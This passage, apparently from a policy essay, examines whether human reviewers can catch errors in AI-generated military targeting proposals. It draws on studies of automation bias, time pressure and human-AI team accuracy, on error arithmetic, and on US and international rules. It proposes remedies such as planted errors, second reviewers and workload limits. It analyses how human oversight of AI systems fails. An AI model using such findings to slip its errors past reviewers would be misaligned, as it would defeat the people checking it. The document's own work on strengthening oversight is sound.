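Most of these results make sense if a hurried person stays with whatever answer is already there. If the machine answers first, the person keeps its answer. Someone who has already committed to an answer needs time to change it, so under a deadline he keeps it whether the machine's advice is good or bad. When the task is so hard that he can't find a target in time, he has no answer of his own to keep and relies more on the machine. Whether the extra reliance helps depends on how reliable the machine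 is.

This explanation is incomplete. In *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024), participants answered before they saw the advice, yet a time limit made them rely on it more, use it less appropriately and answer less accurately. Stress may have made them doubt their first answers. When participants stood to lose money instead, they spent 40% longer on the first answer and 10% longer on the advice, but they still used the advice less well than people without that pressure.

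Deadlines seem to affect experts less than volunteers. Rosbach and colleagues gave their pathologists 10 seconds for half of the images. The pathologists dropped a correct judgement after wrong AI advice in 19 of 280 assessments with the deadline and in 19 of 280 without it. The errors in those cases averaged 28 percentage points with the deadline and 19 without it, but there were too few cases to establish much. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the AI) to 1 (adopting its figure), reliance rose from 0.48 to 0.54 under the deadline. Part of that rise could be noise, because the experts' unaided estimates were also less accurate then, and on this scale an unsteady estimate can look like movement towards the AI.

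A better display does not make up for too little time either. Tatasciore and Loft, in *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, had people accept or reject advice about which uncrewed vehicle to send on a mission. People judged the advice less accurately when they had 12 seconds than when they had 25. Making the aid more transparent improved their accuracy but did not offset the harm from time pressure.

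Planning a strike allows minutes or more. In *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues gave 16 people, mostly MIT students, five minutes to assign Tomahawk cruise missiles to missions. In one scenario, new orders reversed the priorities with 90 seconds left. The odds of asking the computer for a plan doubled, and performance did not change significantly. Some participants refused to use the computer because its plans were not the best possible. The participant who scored highest under pressure accepted its plan as good enough and then changed a pair of assignments. But the computer's plans always met the essential requirements, so accepting one could not lead to disaster the way accepting a wrong target can.

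### Telling right outputs from wrong ones

People with little time judge an output by signs they can check quickly. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) reviews studies in which users took fluent wording or the mere presence of citations as evidence of accuracy. Experienced programmers treated an AI agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. These shortcuts are practical and often right, but they fail when a wrong output looks as polished as a right one.

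*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) provides the broadest evidence on whether people add accuracy. It pools 370 results from 106 experiments that each measured people alone, an AI alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the human-AI combinations, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. The paper reports differences as Hedges' g, which is roughly the gap between two average scores divided by the standard deviation. A value of 0.2 is considered small and 0.5 medium.

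On average across the experiments, people working with an AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two was better on its own (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

The combination gained when people were the better judges. In those experiments it beat both the person and the AI (g = 0.46), while in experiments where the AI was better, adding a person reduced its performance (g = −0.54). Two tasks that used the same experimental design, with an equally accurate AI, show both patterns:

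| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in images | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to overrule the AI. Someone who can barely recognise a fake review, for example, has little basis for deciding which of the AI's answers to reject.

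Tasks that involved choosing among fixed options, as a reviewer does when approving or rejecting a target, showed losses (g = −0.27). Tasks that involved creating something open-ended, such as a text or an image, showed a small gain that was not statistically significant, but the difference between the two types of task was significant. Explanations and confidence figures from the AI made no significant difference.

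The same pattern appears with newer AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) analysed 1,955 results on people working with generative AI, from 420 papers, nearly all of them new. People working with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53). In the 171 results that also included the AI alone, the combination again did worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35). An exploratory analysis found that combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task. Some of the figures may be wrong, because AI agents selected the papers and extracted the numbers, with only small human checks. If machines keep overtaking people at such tasks, a person's veto will improve accuracy in fewer of them.

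That does not make it safe to remove the reviewer from targeting. The "better of the two" is a demanding standard because experimenters pick the winner after seeing the scores, and luck helps decide which one wins. A commander in a new war has to choose beforehand. The AI's score in an experiment also comes from cases with known answers, and no comparable score existed for a machine working from a nine-year-old label in Iran. Finally, most of these experiments measured average performance, and a reviewer who lowers the average slightly may still be worth having if he prevents the few errors that would kill many people.

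### Freedom and willingness to refuse

Reviewers are under pressure to approve, because they may be held responsible for comrades' deaths if they wrongly reject a real threat, but can blame the machine and everyone else who relied on it if they wrongly approve a proposal. Competition adds to this pressure. A participant in *Looks Fine to Me* said, "If we do not use AI tools, we will be behind", because others were using them. In Iran, commanders bypassed warnings about old intelligence to supply targets quickly, so they evidently could have held back but were unwilling to.

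Reviewers may also feel less responsible for the decision. Salatino and colleagues had 36 cadets and officers at Belgium's Royal Military Academy play drone operators and decide within either 4 or 15 seconds whether to attack. In some blocks of trials, an AI gave advice after they had read the scenario. They then rated how responsible they felt on a scale from −100 to 100. The average rating was 75 without the AI and 69 with it, and 73 with 15 seconds and 71 with 4.

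These differences were statistically significant but small on a 200-point scale. Salatino and colleagues report only one effect on decisions, that of scenario type, so feeling less responsible did not visibly change how often people attacked. They also do not say how often the AI's advice was wrong. The experiment therefore cannot show whether participants became less willing to refuse bad advice.

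Experienced people sometimes withhold approval. Captain Rogers held his fire at 20 miles, and Rosbach and colleagues thought the pathologists in their study seemed reluctant to accept AI suggestions that contradicted their first estimates. But the pathologists showed this reluctance whether the AI was right or wrong. Refusals protect against machine errors only if people refuse more often when the machine is wrong than when it is right.

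### Whether a refusal stops the action

An arrangement with a human in the loop meets this condition by definition, at least for the proposal under review, but one with a human on the loop may not. Wood and Rebera describe an autonomous weapon that has travelled out of its operator's communication range, so nobody can halt a mistaken attack once it has begun. A person also cannot refuse a launch he does not know he is triggering, and by Hawley's account this is how a Patriot hit the American F/A-18 in 2003.

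A refusal may also stop a strike without correcting the mistake behind it. If a reviewer rejects a building but nobody changes the database, the same building can appear on the next day's list and go to a colleague who doesn't know about the refusal. Reviewers will eventually approve almost any error that comes up often enough. If they catch 80% of errors each time, a wrong target that comes up on five separate days has a 67% chance of being approved at least once.

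Engineers can do more about this premise than about the other four. They can build a lock that stays closed until someone makes a decision, and they can feed each refusal back into the records. The lock works equally well however busy the day is, but a real attack may arrive while it is still closed.

### How many errors get through

Simple arithmetic shows how much depends on the reviewer. Let N be the number of proposals, e the share that are wrong, and d the share of wrong proposals that the reviewer detects. The number of errors that pass is

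N × e × (1 − d)

The inputs here are illustrative, not measurements of any real system. If 5% of a machine's 1,000 proposals are wrong, there are 50 errors. A reviewer who detects 80% of them lets 10 through, and one who detects 20% lets 40 through.

Reviewers reject good proposals as well. If f is the share of good proposals that they wrongly reject, the number lost is N × (1 − e) × f. For the same 1,000 proposals:

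| Errors detected (d) | Good proposals rejected (f) | Errors passed | Good proposals lost | Approved list that is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | 10 | 95 | 1.2% |
| 20% | 10% | 40 | 95 | 4.5% |
| 20% | 20% | 40 | 190 | 5.0% |

The reviewer in the last row does no better than someone rejecting one proposal in five at random. He lets fewer errors through than the machine would alone, but only because he approves fewer targets, and each approved target is just as likely to be wrong as it was before review. A commander can therefore learn little from a detection rate unless he also knows how many good proposals the reviewer rejects.

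Like the decision to fire, the value of review depends on A, the loss from hitting a wrong target, and B, the loss from sparing a right one. The reviewer in the first row prevents 40 errors but loses 95 good proposals, so review is worthwhile if A is more than about 2.4 times B. The reviewer in the second row loses just as many good proposals but prevents only 10 errors, so A must be more than 9.5 times B. Even weak review is therefore worthwhile for a fixed building, where B is small, but it could do more harm than good when a missile may be falling on a city.

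Ten reviewers working for 24 hours without a break have 14.4 minutes for each of 1,000 proposals. If they work a single eight-hour shift instead, they have 4.8 minutes per proposal. If the machine produces 10,000 proposals during that shift, they have about half a minute for each. Fourteen minutes may be enough to compare a database entry with a recent satellite image, but probably not to trace an intelligence report back to its origin.

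People can review planned targets before the day of the strike. Ten people who start 20 working days earlier have 96 minutes to review each of the 1,000 targets. An early review can go out of date, so somebody still has to check for changes shortly before the attack.

The detection rate is the least certain number in the model, and 80% may be too high. In the first experiment by Swaroop and colleagues, hurried people agreed with 56% of the AI's inferior and wrong answers when they saw its advice first, and with 42% when they answered first. If reviewers missed wrong targets at those rates, 28 or 21 of the 50 errors would get through. The experiment used puzzles about aliens, so it is a poor guide to targeting, but it gives some idea of how much the order of advice could matter.

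The two rates also affect each other. People check a reliable machine less, so improving the machine can reduce d. Suppose engineers halve the error rate to 2.5%, and the reviewers, now more trusting, detect 40% of errors instead of 80%. Then 15 errors pass, up from 10.

### What a person still adds

People have caught serious machine errors. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system detected what looked like an American missile launch. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly believed that the alarm was false and decided not to alert his superiors. Keating suggests that people who want a human in the loop for nuclear weapons presumably have someone like him in mind. Petrov was free to stop the alarm from going further by not reporting it. Judging one extraordinary event is also quite different from judging the six-hundredth target of the day.

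As with the Chinese ship, one success does not show how often review works. People can also introduce errors, as they did on the Vincennes.

Requiring approval also causes delay, which can help even when the reviewer is not very perceptive. Waiting might have saved the British Tornado, and the operation against the Chinese ship might have gone ahead if it had been faster. Delay helps only if new information arrives or somebody uses the time to look for it. A timer could provide the same pause, but a reviewer can also make the telephone call that settles the question.

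The last argument for a human in the loop concerns responsibility. Wood and Rebera hold that people can be morally responsible and machines cannot, so giving people a prominent role preserves a chain of responsibility. This is a good reason to keep people in charge of a system, but not necessarily to have someone approve every output. An F/A-18 pilot, for example, remains responsible during a launch in which he does not touch the controls. Kahn notes that militaries already assign responsibility when ships run aground and aircraft crash, and expects them to do the same for autonomous systems.

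Responsibility can also fall on the wrong person, as it arguably did when an Army board blamed the tactical director for the second Patriot shootdown. A reviewer with half a minute per target and no second source could similarly be blamed for approving a mistake he had little chance of finding. The commander who set the number of proposals and reviewers would have far more control over how many errors got through.

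## Rules and remedies for human oversight

Current rules barely address how many proposals a commander may send to a given number of reviewers. Most concern weapons that can fire without a person's approval, and they largely leave out systems that only propose targets.

### What the American directive covers

The main US policy is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that a person has selected. Both must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The directive sets out which weapons need an extra formal review before the military develops them but, as Lawfare explains, does not ban any type of weapon.

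Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out in *AI Decision Support Systems* that the directive does not cover systems that analyse intelligence, generate target recommendations or rank courses of action. They blame a flawed presumption that such systems preserve human judgment because a person still gives the order. The House Armed Services Committee seems to read the directive the same way. Its 2026 draft of the annual defence bill would have the Pentagon write guidelines for systems used in "operational planning, target development, weaponeering, or engagement recommendation". In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, called this a "big change".

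On 5 June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update to the directive within 90 days and a review every year after that. The deadline was 3 September, but no new version appears to have been publicly reported by early December. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) had written to the defence secretary to ask how the Pentagon would limit the risks if a revision shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgement.

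In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Pentagon official responded to such worries by saying that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". This seems to conflict with the directive's text, which sets conditions for weapons that need no further human action once activated. The Senate committee's draft bill would put "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The bill does not define that judgment, as NOTUS notes, so a reviewer who approved a target every 30 seconds might satisfy the wording.

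### International texts

The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, covers military AI in general, including decision support. Under it, states should train the people who use or approve these systems to understand the systems' limits and be less prone to automation bias. But the declaration is not legally binding, and it provides no method for states to check that the training worked.

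The May 2025 working text of a UN group of government experts on autonomous weapons calls for measures against automation bias among operators. However, it describes an autonomous weapon as one that can identify or select a target and engage it without human intervention in those tasks. A decision aid whose proposals need human approval falls outside that description.

In November 2026, governments meeting in Geneva agreed to start drafting rules on autonomous weapons. Le Poidevin's *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (2026) had reported that both countries looked set to oppose negotiations on a binding text. The experts have two years to write the rules, and governments left open whether they will be binding (Science Diplomat, *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*, 2026). Because the mandate concerns autonomous weapons, the rules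 will probably not cover decision aids unless the drafters widen the definition. The general laws of war, including the duty to take feasible precautions, still apply whatever software an attacker uses.

### Speed, and certification before purchase

Witnesses at the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's September hearing, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), doubted that human approval ensures control. The five witnesses came from Amnesty International USA, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment, the Institute for Innovative Governance and the University of Massachusetts Boston. None represented the Pentagon or a company that builds targeting systems, so the military's view has to come from other sources.

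Those who favour speed have a good argument. Joseph Votel, a retired general, told Task & Purpose that he favours AI in target selection because it can go through huge amounts of data much faster than people. If analysts find a missile launcher an hour late, it may already have fired. Cory Simpson, a former legal adviser to US Special Operations Command, told KTVZ that AI is greatly increasing how fast commanders will have to observe, decide and act. A force that takes longer over each decision may lose people as a result.

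Some of the time AI saves was previously spent on routine work rather than judgement. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said that Maven replaced work across eight or nine systems in which people were "literally moving detections left and right". Automating this work does not reduce oversight. Commanders could use the time saved for checking, or they could use it to handle more targets, in which case each target would get no more attention than before.

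Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, accepts much of the case for speed but argued in April 2026 that Congress should require certification before the military awards a contract. Each system would come with a model card, a standard document listing its training data and their gaps, the conditions in which developers validated it, its known failures, and the uses it is unsuited to. The group cites an early use of Maven in Ukraine. Developers had trained the software's image recognition mostly on Middle Eastern footage, and it was of little use in Ukraine until they added images of the country. Users could have learned of this limitation in advance from a model card.

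Certification would have helped less in Minab, where the error was in an old database entry, not the software. A card also describes only the machine, and it goes out of date when developers change the model. William Bender, a retired Air Force general who supports oversight by Congress, worries that restrictions will stay in place after the technology has improved. Requiring a retest after each major change would address both concerns, though it would slow updates.

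### Training and rehearsal

Seven remedies could strengthen the conditions on which human approval depends, but the evidence for them is uneven:

| Remedy | Where it has been tried |
|---|---|
| Training on the aid's failures | Experiments outside tactical settings |
| Rehearsal under realistic stress | Naval simulators, but not against wrong machine advice |
| Planted errors | Airport security |
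| A second reviewer who has not seen the label | Related experiments in forensics and medicine |
| Dates and sources on every item | Sources tested with language models; dates only proposed |
| Limits on proposals per reviewer | Cancer screening; only proposed for targeting |
| Reversible steps before lethal ones | Naval practice, but not tested as a check on machines |

Training on an aid's failures gives reviewers particular mistakes to look for. Skitka's students followed fewer wrong instructions after an explanation of the errors they might make. Experiencing an aid's failures seems to help more than being told about them. In *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids* (2008), Bahner, Hüper and Manzey had people run a simulated process-control system and gave some of them wrong diagnoses from the aid during training. Those people later checked its diagnoses more thoroughly than people who had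 only been told it could fail, although the training did not prevent every error.

The training's cost is modest, but instructors need the developer to supply examples of real failures, and new ones whenever the software changes. Too many examples could teach people to reject good advice. The people who set the pace need the training too. Rosen and Anderson-Samways would extend it to commanders and technical staff, which makes sense because senior commanders bypassed the warnings in Iran. The June memorandum orders a curriculum on AI's capabilities and limitations but does not mention automation bias.

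Rehearsal is the remedy best supported by tactical research. In *Adaptive Team Coordination* (1999), Entin and Serfaty trained naval teams to change how they shared information as pressure rose, for example by giving colleagues what they would need before they asked. The trained teams improved and did better than a control group. Because the training was meant to improve teamwork under stress, the study provides little evidence on whether a crew would catch a machine's mistake.

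A realistic rehearsal is different for people who plan strikes, because their stress comes from long queues, fatigue and commanders asking for more targets. The rehearsal should reproduce those conditions. It should also include unusual cases, since Hawley found that rote drills left Patriot crews unable to cope with them. These rehearsals take staff and simulators away from other work.

### Planted errors and a second reviewer

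An organisation can find out how often its reviewers catch mistakes by planting errors in their work. Airports already use software that inserts images of weapons into X-ray pictures of ordinary bags and records whether the screener notices. A targeting staff could do the same with an outdated record, or with a building that has become a clinic, provided that the software removes the planted item before it can reach anyone able to order a strike.

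Measuring reviewers' catch rate accurately takes a fair number of planted errors. If reviewers catch 80% of n planted errors, the 95% margin of error is about 1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2/n). With 20 errors this is 18 percentage points either way, and with 100 it is 8. A staff that reviews 1,000 proposals a day and plants errors in 1% of them would have 100 after ten days. The staff should also record how many genuine proposals reviewers reject, since a reviewer who rejects everything catches every planted error.

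Planting errors may also make reviewers more alert. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe and colleagues found that volunteers searching simulated baggage for tools missed 7% of them when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in 100 did. Reviewers who regularly meet planted errors have more reason to keep looking, although people who expect more errors also tend to raise more false alarms. The method takes some review time and may reduce goodwill, and it covers only the kinds of error that someone thought to plant.

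A second reviewer helps only if he has his own grounds for disagreeing. In Skitka's study, pairs who watched the same aid did no better than individuals. If two reviewers each detect 80% of errors, their misses are independent, and either can reject a proposal, together they miss 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. Of the 50 wrong proposals in the earlier example, 2 would pass, compared with 10 for a single reviewer. But if each also independently rejects 10% of good proposals, the good proposals lost rise from 95 to about 180. Sending disagreements to a third person would recover some of these.

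The second reviewer is more likely to judge independently without seeing the machine's label. *Contextual Information Renders Experts Vulnerable to Making Erroneous Identifications* (Dror, Charlton and Péron, 2006) describes a small experiment that shows how much a suggestion can matter. Five fingerprint experts re-examined pairs of prints that they had judged to match years earlier. The researchers told them that the prints came from a notorious case of mistaken identification, and four of the five changed their judgement.

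Hiding the label does not give the second reviewer new evidence, however. A second person with only the Patriot computer's data on the Tornado could have reached the same conclusion without seeing the label. Reviewing every proposal twice also halves the time available for each review. An organisation short of staff could reserve the second review for targets that pose no immediate threat, where delay does the least harm.

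### Dates, limits and reversible steps

Showing a date and source beside every item lets a reviewer see which facts are old and which depend on another machine's output. In an experiment by Kim and colleagues, people relied less on a language model's wrong answers when it gave sources. This offers some support, but the experiment used factual questions, not targets. Nobody appears to have tested how dates affect targeting decisions. Minab is a reason to try showing them, though hopes should be modest because warnings were bypassed there. If the software also held back any building that nobody had confirmed within, say, a year, staff would have to recheck a great many old entries, which is expensive but can be done in peacetime.

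Limiting the number of proposals gives reviewers enough time to check each one properly. If R reviewers work for T minutes and a proper check takes t minutes, they can handle R × T/t proposals. Ten people on an eight-hour shift can check 320 if each check takes 15 minutes. American regulations limit technicians who screen cervical smears to 100 slides in 24 hours. No trial has tested such a limit for targeting, though people judged advice about uncrewed vehicles better when they had 25 seconds than when they had 12. Rosen and Anderson-Samways propose requiring careful review of every AI-generated target at each stage. Without a limit on the number of targets, a busy staff could record these reviews but would not have time to do them carefully.

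A minimum time for each decision is a weaker version of the same idea. Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes a legal minimum of five seconds before an autonomous weapon attacks, with waivers for commanders and exemptions for urgent defence. It bases the figure partly on a laboratory study of how long drivers need to take in the traffic around them, which is much easier than judging whether an aircraft is hostile. The crews that shot down Flight 655 and the Tornado had far longer than five seconds, so the rule would not have changed either case. A five-second pause with a clear notice might have helped the tactical director who launched a missile unintentionally. The group says the delay is necessary for oversight but does not guarantee it.

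Under workload limits, genuine targets wait for review or the military must find more reviewers, so someone has to be willing to enforce the limits. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want a named person to be accountable for each engagement, and Senator Kirsten Gillibrand has proposed a clear chain of human accountability, according to Defense One's *New bill aims to regulate military uses of AI* (2026). Naming the commander who sets the workload, rather than the reviewer, would give that commander a reason to keep it manageable.

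Decision-makers can use reversible steps to gather evidence while a mistake can still be undone. A ship can change course to see whether an aircraft follows, and planners can order a new image of a building. In the simulator, though, naval teams seldom changed course to test a contact. Such steps take time and can provoke an opponent or reveal a ship's position, and the response may be ambiguous, as Flight 655's silence was. Each step must also be as reversible as it looks. The order to ready the Patriot launchers in 2003 looked more reversible than it was.

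### Testing the system with its crew

A developer's test of a machine measures its error rate but not d, the share of errors that reviewers catch. That share depends on both the machine and the crew, and it changes with the display, the workload and how much the crew has come to trust the machine. A test in which every output is correct, like the Navy's trial of its prototype display, cannot measure d.

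A better trial would compare the crew alone, the machine alone and the crew with the machine, on the same cases and at the busiest pace the military expects. The machine's wrong outputs should resemble known failures, such as an outdated record, a friendly aircraft with a dead transponder, or two contacts with swapped numbers. The testers would count how many errors the reviewers caught and how many good proposals they rejected, and note whether they opened the underlying evidence.

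At a realistic error rate of 1%, a trial needs 10,000 proposals to include 100 wrong ones. Raising the rate to 20% cuts that to 500 proposals, but reviewers who see errors that often will probably be more watchful than they would be in service. The detection rate from such a trial is therefore best treated as an upper estimate, which can be corrected by planting errors once the system is in use.

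The June memorandum gave officials 120 days to submit standard methods for testing AI in national security. It defines reliability as a system's ability to perform as required, without failure, under given conditions. A system can meet that definition without a human operator. If the methods, or the model card that Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes, also required measuring how often trained crews catch the system's mistakes, a buyer could compare a more accurate system with a slightly less accurate one whose mistakes crews catch more often.
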